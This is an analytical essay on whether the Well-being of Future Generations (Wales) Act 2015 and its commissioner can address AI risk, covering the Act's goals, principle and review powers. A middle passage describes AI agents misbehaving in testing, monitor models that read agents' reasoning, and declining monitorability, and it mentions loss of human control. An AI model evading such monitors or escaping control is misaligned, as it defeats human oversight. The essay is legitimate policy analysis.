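# Can the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act and similar sustainability laws reach AI risk?

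## What does the Wales Act require, and what is meant by AI risk?

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 (the Wales Act) requires public bodies in Wales to pursue sustainable development and, in doing so, to weigh the needs of people not yet born. It applies to the Welsh Ministers, who head the devolved government in Cardiff, and to councils, health boards and other bodies, including the National Library. It also created the post of Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, to act as guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker holds it until 2030.

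The people who made the law had climate change, poverty and the legacy of heavy industry in mind. Since then, governments and researchers have come to worry that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do harm on a very large scale, and future generations would have a great deal to lose from that. Whether a law written around well-being and the environment can do anything about it depends on what the law requires and on which of several quite different dangers people mean by AI risk.

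### Where the Act came from

The Act's central idea, sustainable development, predates Welsh self-government. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future*, known as the Brundtland report, defined it as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The definition rests on two concepts, needs and limits. The report gives priority to the essential needs of the world's poor, and it holds that the state of technology and social organisation limits how much the environment can supply, now and later.

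The World Commission on Environment and Development was thinking mainly of soils, forests, fuels and water. It warned that a technical development may solve an immediate problem but lead to a greater one, and it listed "reorienting technology and managing risk" among its critical objectives. But the minimum it set was ecological: development must not endanger the natural systems that support life. Near the end of its report, it suggested that some countries might appoint an "ombudsman" for present and future generations, who would act as an environmental watchdog. The Welsh commissioner's role recognisably derives from this proposal.

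Wales had a legal duty on sustainable development almost from the start of devolution, but the duty was limited to producing a document. The *Government of Wales Act 1998* required the new National Assembly to make a scheme setting out how it proposed to promote sustainable development, and the *Government of Wales Act 2006* passed that task to the Welsh Ministers. According to *Our central organising principle*, an essay from the think tank the Institute of Welsh Affairs, the first explicit attempt to tie the whole government to the duty came in 2009, when ministers published a scheme called One Wales: One Planet.

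Jane Davidson, the minister who proposed the law, recalls in *#FutureGen* that a decade in office had persuaded her that promoting sustainable development was too weak. She thought public bodies needed a duty to deliver it, with auditors checking and an independent commissioner holding them to account. Welsh Labour put the idea in its 2011 manifesto. That June, the environmental barrister Peter Roderick, working for the charity WWF, sketched what such an act might contain, including respect for environmental limits and the precautionary principle (roughly, that lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off action against serious harm). The Act as passed includes prevention among the things bodies must consider, but not precaution. This omission is relevant to AI, where much of the argument is about harms that nobody has yet seen.

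The Act began as a Sustainable Development Bill. By Davidson's account, the name caused problems because people inside and outside government took it to mean an environmental bill, and the First Minister's team moved it to Jeff Cuthbert, the minister for communities and tackling poverty. Cuthbert thought the title would mean nothing to his constituents, who lived in one of the poorest parts of Wales, so it became "well-being of future generations". The law's sponsors deliberately made it broader than an environmental statute, which helps the case for applying it to AI.

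On 18 February 2014 Peter Davies, who then held a non-statutory post as commissioner for sustainable futures, also launched a national conversation called The Wales We Want, which asked the public what country they hoped to leave to their children and grandchildren. Cynnal Cymru, which ran the exercise with the government, reports in *The Wales We Want National Conversation* that in the first year 6,474 people took part in more than 100 conversations and 150 volunteers signed up as "Futures Champions". Davidson reports that climate change was by far the most critical issue, followed by the environment, jobs, education and health. The final report drew on the conversations to set out seven foundations for the well-being of future generations. They cover early childhood, communities, environmental limits, the local economy, inequality, democratic participation and culture, but not technology.

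Cuthbert introduced the Bill on 7 July 2014. It then had six goals, as Cardiff University's *The future we want, within our limits* (2015) notes, and gained a seventh before it passed. According to Law Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Assembly (now the Senedd) passed the Bill on 17 March 2015 and it received Royal Assent on 29 April. Every party except the Welsh Conservatives supported it. Most of the duties took effect in April 2016.

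### How the Act works

Section 2 of the Wales Act defines sustainable development as a process of improving the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. The action taken must aim at a set of goals and follow a principle.

The Act sets seven well-being goals. Under five of them, Wales should become prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible. The other two are for cohesive communities, and for a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. Each goal has a short statutory description, and whether the goals cover AI risk depends largely on how broadly those descriptions are read.

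Section 3 of the Act says that each public body "must carry out sustainable development". The body must set and publish well-being objectives designed to maximise its contribution to all seven goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It must also publish a statement explaining how the objectives serve the goals, what steps it will take, how it will fund them each year and when it expects to finish. Each body therefore writes its own programme, within the direction set by the law. Because the body takes these steps "in exercising its functions", the duty affects how it does its existing work but gives it no new functions. A library, for example, pursues the goals through its library services.

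*The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Senedd, counts 55 public bodies under the duty. Eight joined in 2024. The Centre for Digital Public Services left in March 2026, when the Welsh Government took it back into its own organisation. Digital Health and Care Wales, an NHS body, remains on the list, which includes no technology companies.

The sustainable development principle in section 5 closely follows Brundtland's definition. A body must act in a manner which "seeks to ensure" that present needs are met without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Davidson recalls that she and the campaigners disliked "seek to ensure", which they thought was government lawyers' cautious wording, and pressed for a requirement to deliver. They got a firm "must" in section 3, but "seeks to ensure" stayed in section 5. Section 5 omits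 Brundtland's two accompanying concepts. The principle therefore refers to "needs" with no special mention of the environment, and a future person's need not to be killed or disempowered by a machine fits that wording about as well as a need for clean water does.

To act in this way, a body must take account of five things, which officials call the five ways of working: long-term, prevention, integration, collaboration and involvement. Suppose a health board is considering buying an AI tool that writes up consultations. Thinking long-term, it would ask whether a tool that saves hours now could cause problems in fifteen years, for example if clinicians lose a skill or the board cannot leave its supplier. Prevention would mean paying for tests before the tool reaches a ward rather than for repairs afterwards. Integration would mean noticing that a tool which serves the goal of a healthier Wales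 may work badly in Welsh, and so undermine the goal for language and culture. The board might collaborate with other health boards and buy jointly. It would also involve patients and staff, and make sure those it heard from reflected the diversity of its area.

A board that weighs all this honestly and then buys the tool has probably complied. Section 5 requires it to take the five matters into account and to aim for the right result, but leaves the decision to the board.

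The Act also sets a cycle that runs from one Senedd election to the next, and the election of May 2026 restarted it. The Welsh Ministers had six months from then to publish new well-being objectives, which last until the next election. They have twelve months to publish a Future Trends Report, with predictions about the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of Wales. In preparing it they must take account of United Nations action on its Sustainable Development Goals and of the latest assessment of climate risks to the United Kingdom. The Act lists no comparable source on technology, but ministers may still cover it. Later in the cycle, the commissioner publishes a Future Generations Report on how public bodies should improve, which those bodies must take into account when they set or revise their objectives. The first two appeared in 2020 and 2025, and the next is due in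 2029.

Ministers also choose national indicators to measure Wales's progress towards the goals, and set milestones for them. The 50 indicators, listed in the Welsh Government's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Essentials Guide*, include healthy babies, air quality, fair pay, loneliness, flood risk and the number of people who can speak Welsh (the milestone is a million by 2050). Artificial intelligence is not among them. The closest indicator is the last, the share of people who are "digitally included". An annual report tracks the indicators, and the results for 2025 were mixed. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* briefing of July 2026, which advises the new government on its programme, describes overall progress as slow, with many goals off track.

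The Act puts a Public Services Board in every council area, made up of the council, the health board, the fire and rescue authority and the environmental body, Natural Resources Wales. Each board also invites the police, probation services, voluntary groups and the Welsh Ministers to take part. The board studies well-being in its area, then writes a local plan and reports on it every year. Several areas have merged their boards, so the 22 councils now share 13 boards.

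Two offices oversee public bodies under the Act. The commissioner promotes the sustainable development principle, monitors whether bodies are meeting their objectives, and may advise them, review their conduct and make recommendations. The Auditor General for Wales must examine each body at least once in every electoral cycle and report to the Senedd. The audit tests whether a body followed the principle when it set its objectives and took steps towards them, so a body could do well even if Wales as a whole moved further from a goal. Minnis notes that the two offices have signed a memorandum of understanding because their roles are so closely related.

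### Three kinds of AI concern

The same July 2026 briefing from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales mentions AI once, in a description of Walker's strategy, which includes AI and food as focuses of its mission for a "well-being economy". That mission is a natural fit for only some of the concerns people have about AI. The term "AI risk" covers three concerns, which differ in who causes the harm, where it falls and what would stop it.

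One kind of AI risk comes from everyday use. Most current AI systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and a system that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them, for instance when an employer uses it to sift job applications or a council uses it to flag families for a visit. Firms may also use AI to do work they used to pay people for. When services move to a chatbot, they become harder to reach for people without a decent internet connection or the confidence to use it, a problem known as digital exclusion. Current technology can already cause these harms. They build up through many separate choices by employers, suppliers and public bodies, and whoever made a bad choice can often reverse it by changing a contract or having staff answer the phone again.

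A different concern is the footprint of data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. They use a lot of electricity, many use water for cooling, and they take up land that a town might want for something else. The harm depends on the building's size, location and power supply, not on whether its computers are training a dangerous model or suggesting recipes. Planners and environmental regulators have long experience with this sort of problem because, for their purposes, a data centre is another large industrial user.

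AI risk also includes catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two main fears are that someone will misuse a model, perhaps to attack critical computer systems or make a biological weapon, and that humans will lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Writers call the risk existential when it could lead to human extinction or damage from which humanity never recovers. The harm could occur far from where the model was built, and no later decision could repair it. A guardian of future generations has an obvious reason to be concerned with this risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

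Some of the better evidence on how seriously to take this third concern comes from the UK Government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. By the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas of research as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, the strength of safeguards, and influence on people. The institute does much of its testing before a model is released, which gives it a view that outside critics do not have.

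On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Companies now use AI models as agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and in recent incidents, one of them in the institute's own testing, some agents have not. A common safeguard is to have a second AI model, called a monitor, read the agent's actions, and often its written reasoning about what to do next, so that the monitor can step in before harm is done. This works only if misbehaviour leaves a trace that the monitor can recognise, a property the institute calls monitorability.

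*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that announcement, tracked the features of frontier models that make such monitoring possible. Many are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. The institute had warned in May that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened, and the December results bear this out. The results do not give a probability of catastrophe, since a model that is hard to monitor may still behave well. But the institute also states that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, "is not solved". Until it is, people are relying on being able to catch bad behaviour, and the means of doing so are declining. That seems enough to treat catastrophic risk as a current issue for public policy, whatever probability one assigns to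 it.

In practice, a single decision can raise all three concerns. A Welsh council might buy a chatbot that treats some residents unfairly, runs in a data centre that strains the local grid, and depends on a frontier model from a company whose next system could be dangerous. Someone who objects to the purchase can switch between these complaints without noticing, but each needs its own evidence and its own remedy. Running the data centre entirely on wind power and without fresh water would not help keep a model under control, and a worldwide ban on dangerous models would still leave many harmless ones using electricity that households need.

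The one real link between AI's environmental footprint and catastrophic risk is computing power. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of it, so limits on data centres could in principle slow them down. But that would happen only if they needed the particular data centre being limited and couldn't find the same capacity elsewhere.

### Four questions to ask of the law

Does the law's subject matter cover the harm? A statute about well-being might cover a danger its drafters never considered, if its wording is broad enough. Does it bind the people who cause the harm? A law can cover a danger but place its duties on other people. Does it give anyone the power to change what those people do? Advice is useful, but a company or a minister can ignore it. And does the office in charge have the staff and knowledge to tell a serious warning from a weak one?

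The M4 relief road helps to show what the Wales Act was built for. The Welsh Government planned the road but, as Davidson records, decided against it because of the environmental consequences. The Act plainly covers that kind of harm, and it binds the Welsh Ministers, who made the decision and could stop the road themselves. The evidence was also familiar, consisting of traffic forecasts and ecological surveys that a small office of generalists can read with some help. By contrast, to judge whether the safeguards on a frontier AI model are adequate, an office would need people who can interpret results like those the AI Security Institute published in December 2026.

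## Do the Act's well-being goals cover harm from frontier AI?

The Act's seven goals describe the kind of country Wales should be, rather than dangers to avoid. According to the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Bill* (2015), ministers wanted each goal to state a condition that people in Wales would want to live in, and they kept the number of goals small to avoid a "wish list". The goals mention neither epidemics nor AI. A goal therefore covers a harm if a public body that made the harm less likely, or less severe, would be helping to bring about the condition the goal describes.

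This test may be too easy to pass, because any large enough catastrophe meets it. An AI system that killed half the population would leave Wales neither healthy nor prosperous, but so would an asteroid, and nobody thinks the Act makes public bodies responsible for asteroids. A more useful test is whether a goal's wording points to the harm clearly enough for a body to set an objective about it and defend that choice to an auditor. The goals differ a good deal on this.

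### Resilience and the natural world

The "resilient Wales" goal in the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* covers catastrophic risk less clearly than its name suggests, because its definition centres on ecosystems. Section 4 describes a nation that looks after "a biodiverse natural environment", with ecosystems healthy enough to support "social, economic and ecological resilience and the capacity to adapt to change", and gives climate change as an example of such change.

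The goal's wording is ambiguous about what the nation must maintain. If the ecosystems provide both the resilience and the capacity to adapt, then the goal is about nature, and an attack on hospital computers falls outside it. But the sentence can also mean that the nation must maintain its own capacity to adapt, alongside its environment. On that reading, the goal covers preparing for unexpected harm from AI.

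The drafting history favours the interpretation about nature. In the Bill ministers introduced, the goal described the natural environment itself and did not mention a nation. The Welsh Government's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Bill* (2015), a table of amendments from that February, contains a version describing a nation that uses natural resources "in a way and at a rate" that keeps the environment healthy. Ministers explained that they wanted to emphasise environmental limits. The Assembly considered the last amendments on 10 March, and the final text dropped the phrase about natural resources but kept the nation and the climate example. The Welsh-language version of the February draft joins resilience to the capacity to adapt with *ynghyd â* ("together with"), which fits the interpretation about nature slightly better but does not exclude the other.

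The Welsh Government's own explanations, however, support a broader reading of the resilience goal. Its *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) state that every goal has economic, social, environmental and cultural aspects. Its memorandum links long-term thinking to the resilience goal on the ground that predicting challenges helps people, organisations and businesses prepare for them. In the Welsh Government's *What is the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act?*, officials match the 50 national indicators to the goals, and under a resilient Wales they list poverty, a sense of community and taking part in sport as well as soils and water quality. They call the matching provisional, but if they count sport as evidence of resilience, they have little basis for objecting that a plan for cyber-attacks is too far removed from ecosystems.

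A public body could probably rely on this goal to prepare for disruption from AI, though it would be wise to cite another goal as well. The wording suits preparation better than prevention, because people can adapt to a catastrophe only if they survive it. Even the strictest interpretation would cover one kind of AI catastrophe, in which someone uses a model to engineer a disease of crops or wild animals, because this would damage ecosystems directly.

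### Effects beyond Wales

The goal of a globally responsible Wales is unusual because it describes conduct. When a globally responsible nation does anything to improve its own well-being, it considers whether that action "may make a positive contribution to global well-being". This is the only goal that expressly covers people outside Wales, which matters because the worst harms from frontier AI would fall on people everywhere.

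Suppose that the Welsh Ministers, hoping to create jobs, offer a grant to a company that will build a data centre and train frontier models in it. Under this goal, they should also consider how the centre may affect people elsewhere, including through any contribution to catastrophic risk. But if ministers do nothing and a company in California trains a dangerous model, the goal does not apply, because there is no Welsh action whose effects anyone could weigh.

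The February draft had the nation take account of "the contribution it is making" to global well-being. In the final text, it takes account of whether its actions "may" make a "positive" contribution. Adding "may" helps the goal cover AI risk because it brings in effects that are only possible, as catastrophic ones are. Adding "positive" is less helpful, because a government lawyer could argue that ministers need only look for possible benefits. That argument seems weak, since nobody can tell whether a contribution is positive without counting the harm. The Welsh Government's statutory guidance, *Shared Purpose* (2016), also states that what Wales does can have "positive and adverse impacts" elsewhere.

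The global well-being goal has the wording that best fits frontier AI, but the same guidance makes it narrower in practice. The guidance connects the goal to the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, then suggests that public bodies concentrate on cutting carbon and on sustainable buying. A summary by the law firm Blake Morgan, *Statutory guidance on the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, records that both suggestions survived an update in July 2024. They are only suggestions, so a council may go further, but public bodies already find the goal hard to apply even to familiar issues. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A globally responsible Wales* reports that they are not giving "clear and credible accounts" of their positive contributions to the world.

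### Health, prosperity and the other goals

The goal of "a healthier Wales" describes a society in which "physical and mental well-being is maximised" and people understand which choices benefit future health. The definition does not limit the causes of ill health. A health board that set an objective about epidemics, including one that could be started with the help of an AI model, would have clear support in the text. The same words also support buying an AI tool that reads scans well, so a board has to weigh the technology's health benefits against its risks.

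The prosperity goal gives stronger reasons both to restrain AI and to promote it. Its definition begins with an "innovative, productive and low carbon society" that recognises the limits of the global environment, then turns to skills, wealth and fair work. The opening words cover a data centre's electricity use almost explicitly, and the rest covers job losses from AI. The goal covers catastrophe only indirectly, because a ruined economy generates no wealth. The word "innovative" also gives ministers a respectable reason to attract AI companies.

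The background to the goals presents technology in the same way. The Welsh Government's memorandum reviews eight long-term challenges that ministers considered, from poverty to the decline of the Welsh language. It describes new technology as innovation, without which Wales "runs the risk of a declining standard of living", and does not mention the possibility that a technology might itself be a long-term challenge.

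The remaining goals mostly suit harms from everyday use. Software that sifts job applications unfairly directly undermines the goal of a more equal Wales, in which people can fulfil their potential whatever their background. The culture goal protects the Welsh language, in which an AI service may work badly. Cohesive communities are "attractive, viable, safe and well-connected", and "safe" in its ordinary sense can include safety from an attack carried out with AI, though the surrounding words suggest the drafters were thinking of streets and neighbourhoods.

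None of the seven goals covers the fear of losing human control to frontier AI well. People might lose control of their future to AI systems without anyone falling ill or losing income, at least for some time. The national conversation that accompanied the Bill produced a foundation about taking part in democracy, but no goal is specifically about self-government. A commissioner worried about this would do better to rely on the sustainable development principle.

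### One attack and seven goals

Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to find flaws in software shared by hospitals and water companies across Britain, and attacks them all at once. Hospitals lose their records and cancel operations. Water pumps stop, and much of Wales has no safe tap water for a week.

The health goal clearly applies, because patients die who would otherwise have lived. The cohesion goal applies just as clearly, because communities without water or a working hospital are neither viable nor safe. Prosperity also suffers when factories and restaurants close, although an economy can often make up a week's lost output later.

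The equality goal covers the attack less clearly. The attack is hardest on people who can't drive to an emergency water point or stay with relatives elsewhere, but the goal concerns people's chance to fulfil their potential. A week of hardship affects that chance only if it does lasting damage, for instance to a child who misses treatment.

The resilience goal again raises the question of whether it covers only ecosystems. Even on that reading, the attack would count if sewage works failed along with the pumps, because untreated waste would run into the rivers. The attack would barely affect culture and the Welsh language, beyond some closed museums and cancelled events. The global responsibility goal does not apply to Wales as a victim. It would have applied earlier if a Welsh public body had made the attack easier, such as by helping to pay for the model's development.

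The health goal alone is enough to justify a health board's objective of keeping its wards running without computers. So the goals cover the harm in the sense that protecting people in Wales from it is a proper aim under the Act. A safer AI model would also serve the goals, since it too would save Welsh patients. But a public body pursues its objectives "in exercising its functions", and no health board has the function of deciding how a developer trains its models.

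### How wide is the guardian's role?

The commissioner's role is worded differently. Section 18 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* gives the commissioner a general duty to promote the sustainable development principle, and in particular to be a "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The commissioner must also encourage public bodies to take greater account of the long-term effects of what they do.

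On a wide reading, guardianship covers anything that threatens future people's ability to meet their needs, whether it is a drought, a public debt or a machine. Section 18 also does not mention Wales. Minnis adds the words "in Wales" after "future generations" when he summarises the duty for members of the Senedd.

Courts generally assume that each part of an Act has its own effect, which supports the wide reading of guardianship. Section 18 lists encouraging public bodies separately, so the Assembly would have had no reason to mention guardianship if it meant only that.

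A narrow reading relies on the order of the Act's words, in which the commissioner promotes a principle and acts as guardian in doing so. Section 5 defines that principle only as how public bodies must act, and section 2 ties sustainable development to the well-being of Wales. On this reading, the commissioner's job as guardian is to watch over Welsh public bodies for the sake of Wales. The Act's long title supports this, since it describes a commissioner who will "advise and assist public bodies". The overview in section 1 does too, because it describes the commissioner as promoting the needs of future generations "by monitoring and reporting" on how those bodies set and pursue their objectives.

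It is also unclear how far "the well-being of Wales" covers the well-being of individuals. In its 2016 guidance, the Welsh Government distinguishes the two and explains the Act's term by reference to the economy, society, environment and culture across Wales. The Tertiary Education and Research (Wales) Act 2022 expressly defines the same phrase to include "all or any persons resident or present in Wales", but the 2015 Act has no such definition. The difference could matter to someone whom an algorithm has treated unfairly, though it hardly matters for a catastrophe, which would damage the economy and society on any definition.

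### Does the rest of the Act limit the subject?

Climate change is the only topic that the Act names in the commissioner's power to give advice, but this gives the narrow reading little support. Under section 19, advice to public bodies "includes" advice on climate change, and an example after "includes" does not normally exclude anything. The old rule of interpretation that mentioning one thing excludes others therefore has little force here. The Welsh Government's notes on the section also treat climate change as part of a general power. The Assembly seems to have wanted to ensure that the power covered climate change rather than to exclude other topics.

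The rules on official evidence seem to favour a narrow reading more strongly, but they leave ministers room to include evidence about AI. The Future Trends Report must contain "predictions of likely future trends" in the well-being of Wales, and its compulsory sources concern only the United Nations goals and climate risk. The word "likely" makes it harder to include catastrophic AI risk, which a person can think improbable but still worth preventing. However, section 11 also allows ministers to add any related data they consider appropriate, and the Welsh Government's memorandum states that the report should assess "uncertainties facing Wales" against global trends. The weakening of monitorability that the AI Security Institute measured in 2026 is a trend, and ministers could include it if they explained how it relates to Wales.

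The Act's goals are the only limit on what subjects the national indicators can cover. Under section 10, an indicator must be something that people can measure against a particular outcome, either with numbers or by describing its quality. Ministers choose the period, and the measurement may relate to all or part of Wales. They may revise the indicators at any time after consulting the commissioner, the other public bodies and anyone else they think appropriate. The share of hospitals that could run for three days without their computers would qualify as an indicator. The chance that AI destroys civilisation would be much harder to fit in, because it could be measured against an outcome only after the catastrophe, when nobody would be collecting statistics. The current indicators include little on digital technology because ministers chose them that way, and ministers could choose different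 ones without amending the Act.

The principle derives from the Brundtland report, which was mainly about the environment and poverty but also gave a chapter to peace and security. The report ranked nuclear war as the gravest danger facing the environment, so sustainable development has from the beginning included the danger of a technology that could wreck civilisation.

Ordinary rules of interpretation also tend to support the wide reading on subject matter. Courts read the words in context and in light of the Act's purpose. They may use explanatory notes to understand the background, but the notes can't override the text. They usually apply an Act to later developments of the same kind as those it was meant to deal with.

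In 2003, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* that a 1990 law on human embryos covered embryos made by a cloning technique without fertilisation, although the law's definition referred to fertilisation. Lord Bingham explained that a court could not stretch an Act about dogs to cover cats, but could apply it to an animal that people had only later come to regard as a dog. The Wales Act protects the ability of future people to meet their needs. A disaster that kills them, or leaves them without food and medicine, seems to be the same kind of harm as those its drafters knew about.

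The Welsh Government has already used one unforeseen threat to justify the Act. Its guide lists coronavirus, alongside climate change and poverty, among the challenges that explain why Wales needs the law. The Assembly passed the Act nearly five years before the disease was known.

The *Government of Wales Act 2006* could count against the wide reading, because it requires courts, where possible, to read an Act of the Assembly as narrowly as is needed to keep it within the Assembly's powers. This rule would be a serious obstacle to using the guardian duty to regulate AI companies. It would be much less of an obstacle to a commissioner publishing a warning about AI, because a warning doesn't regulate anyone.

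### Matching the reading to the act

The right reading depends on the task, because the Act describes the commissioner's tasks in different terms. For public statements about frontier AI, the wide reading is stronger. A commissioner who argues that Welsh public bodies should take catastrophic risk seriously is promoting the principle on either reading, and the guardian duty gives good support for explaining the danger itself as well. The Act also sets no limit on the subjects the commissioner can advise a public body about.

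The commissioner can advise anyone else only if the commissioner considers that they are taking, or wish to take, steps that may contribute to the well-being goals. The AI Security Institute would qualify easily. A developer that wanted help protecting Welsh hospitals would too, but one with no interest in such work might not.

The commissioner's research power is narrower. It covers the goals, the indicators and the principle, together with related matters that affect the well-being of Wales. The commissioner could clearly study whether the indicators omit AI risk, or how Welsh services depend on a few AI suppliers. Technical research on how to align a model would fall outside the power unless someone could explain how it relates to the goals or the principle, as well as why it matters.

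The narrow reading is clearly correct for a section 20 review. The commissioner may examine only how a public body takes account of the long term when setting well-being objectives and trying to meet them under section 3. The commissioner could ask whether the Welsh Ministers had considered catastrophic risk before adopting an objective to expand AI, but could not examine whether a company's model was safe, except as background to what the ministers had done. The Act's wording ties the commissioner's more formal powers more closely to Welsh public bodies than the less formal ones.

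The Act's goals are broad enough to include AI, but the text permits public bodies to act on AI risk more clearly than it requires them to. A goal such as maximising health leaves so much to a body's judgement that, on the text alone, it would be hard to show that a council had breached it by never considering frontier AI. Critics have dismissed the Act as merely "aspirational" and legally unenforceable, a verdict that Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation*, consider too simple.

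### If there are no future generations

The principle is hard to apply to the greatest danger, human extinction. It protects the ability of future generations to meet their needs, but if everyone dies, there will be no future generations whose ability could be compromised. Logicians would call the principle vacuously satisfied, because "every future person can meet their needs" is true if there are no future people.

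Jan Narveson argued in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. On that view, people who are never born lose nothing, and extinction is bad only because of what it does to those who are alive.

Derek Parfit took the opposite side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving one per cent could rebuild and civilisation might then last for an immensely long time. He expected most people to rank the two differences the other way round. Hans Jonas reached a similar priority for a different reason in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), where the duty to ensure that humanity exists comes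 before any duty about how its members live.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argues that a way of life that could in principle be sustained forever may still leave humanity exposed to a disaster that ends it. He therefore suggests aiming for a sustainable trajectory, one that leads towards lasting safety, rather than a sustainable state. The Wales Act does not settle this issue. Its wording presupposes that there will be future generations and leaves open only how well they will be able to live.

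In practice, however, the puzzle can be avoided, because many of the people the principle protects are already alive. The Welsh Government's 2016 guidance explains that "future generations" means "the people born and living at the same time", and that it includes children, young people and older people. The passage is about whom public bodies should consult, so it should not be read as a considered answer to Narveson, but it does show that ministers had living people in mind as well as the unborn. A girl born in Swansea this year could still be alive in 2110, and an AI catastrophe that killed her in 2040 would end her ability to meet her needs.

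The timescale also helps. Under the guidance, public bodies should look at least ten years ahead, with 25 years, about a generation, as best practice and longer periods in some contexts. Many of the dangers people fear from frontier AI could arrive within that time. The principle also refers to the needs of the present, which a disaster that kills the living would leave unmet. The only extinction left out would be one that harmed nobody alive, for instance if people everywhere freely stopped having children, and that is not what people fear from frontier AI. Courts also try to avoid absurd results, and it would be absurd if a public body could comply with a duty to future generations by helping to ensure that there were none.

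This answer brings extinction within the Act but limits how much it counts. If the people who matter are those alive now and those who will soon be born, then the death of everyone in Wales is the loss of a little over three million people and of the next generation of children. It does not include the loss of later centuries, which made such a difference to Parfit. A commissioner who wanted to put AI ahead of poverty or flooding would therefore have to show that the danger was probable enough, and close enough, to matter to children already at school. The commissioner could not rely on the enormous number of people who might one day exist.

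## What can the commissioner make anyone do?

The commissioner can require a public body to hand over information during a formal review and to publish a response to the recommendations that follow. Most of the commissioner's other powers depend on persuasion. The commissioner cannot fine anybody, cancel a contract or order a company to withdraw an AI model.

### Advice, research and encouragement

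Section 19 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* covers the commissioner's everyday work. Besides the advice and research already described, the commissioner may help public bodies (though not with money), comment on the local plans of Public Services Boards, and encourage bodies to work together. The last of these may be the most useful for AI. Wales has seven health boards, and if several wanted the same AI agent, the commissioner could urge them to test it jointly rather than each relying on the supplier's word.

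Nobody has to ask for this advice or follow it, and the commissioner may not know when it is needed. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's inquiry into the Act's first ten years, records the Institute of Welsh Affairs' complaint that public bodies need not involve the commissioner when they draft their objectives. Walker asked the committee for a duty on public bodies to send him their objectives, plans and annual reports. Without that duty, he could first learn of a risky AI purchase from press reports.

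Under section 21, the commissioner may also recommend changes to the well-being goals or national indicators when advising the Welsh Ministers, and must publish any such recommendation. Walker could use this power to propose an indicator of how well hospitals would cope without their computers. The ministers would have no duty to adopt it, because the duty to follow recommendations applies only to those made in a section 20 review. They might still have to publish a reply, because section 22 requires a public body to respond to "a recommendation made by the Commissioner" without specifying which kind.

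### Reviews and recommendations

In a section 20 review, a public body must provide any information the commissioner considers relevant, unless the law prohibits disclosure. The commissioner may review several bodies at once, must take account of any examination by the Auditor General, and must publish a report. If the review overlaps with an inquiry by the Welsh Language Commissioner, the two commissioners can publish joint findings. This would suit a case where an AI service worked badly in Welsh.

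The report may recommend what a body should do to meet its objectives, or how it should set them. Under section 22 the body "must take all reasonable steps" to follow the recommendation unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or it decides on an alternative course of action. The body makes both judgements itself. It must then publish its response, including its reasons if it does not follow the recommendation and anything it will do instead.

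Walker told the committee that public bodies must respond to his recommendations but do not have to carry them out. He called section 20 "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power" he has. This slightly understates the legal duty, since a body that neither followed a recommendation nor gave a reason would be breaking the law. In practice, though, he is about right, because a well-advised body can decline a recommendation by giving a reason.

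The Welsh Ministers could give the commissioner's recommendations more weight without changing the Act. They can issue guidance on how other public bodies should respond to recommendations, and those bodies must take it into account. Ministers could, for instance, advise health boards to follow the commissioner's recommendations on AI unless doing so would harm patients. The power covers only "other public bodies", so guidance would not strengthen recommendations made to the ministers themselves.

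Sophie Howe completed two section 20 reviews, one of them on how public bodies buy goods and services. As Wales 247 reported, that review found that public bodies focused on short-term cost and process and so missed chances to get wider benefits from their spending. It found some good practice, such as a primary school in the Vale of Glamorgan that was to be the first net zero carbon school in Wales, but little effort to make such schools the norm.

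The other review examined the Welsh Government itself. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review 2022*, it began on 31 January 2022 and included more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others. The commissioner's summary of the findings, *A government fit for future generations* (2022), came out that December and credited the Act with helping to move the public sector away from short-term thinking and working in silos. A review on this scale takes most of a year, during which a frontier AI developer may replace its leading model more than once.

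Walker announced a third review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), in July 2026. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes a review of how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy. Walker wants a faster move to renewable energy, with communities owning more of it and gaining more from it. He planned to gather views in July and August and announce the formal review's precise focus in October. The review could cover the electricity that data centres use, because public bodies have to plan for that demand, but not the safety of the AI models running in them.

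It is hard to tell how much these reviews achieve. The Institute of Welsh Affairs told the committee that it was unclear whether they had changed anything. Howe replied, in effect, that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is her own account. She also pointed out that reviews are expensive and that the commissioner relies on ministers to fund them, which is a problem when the ministers themselves are under review.

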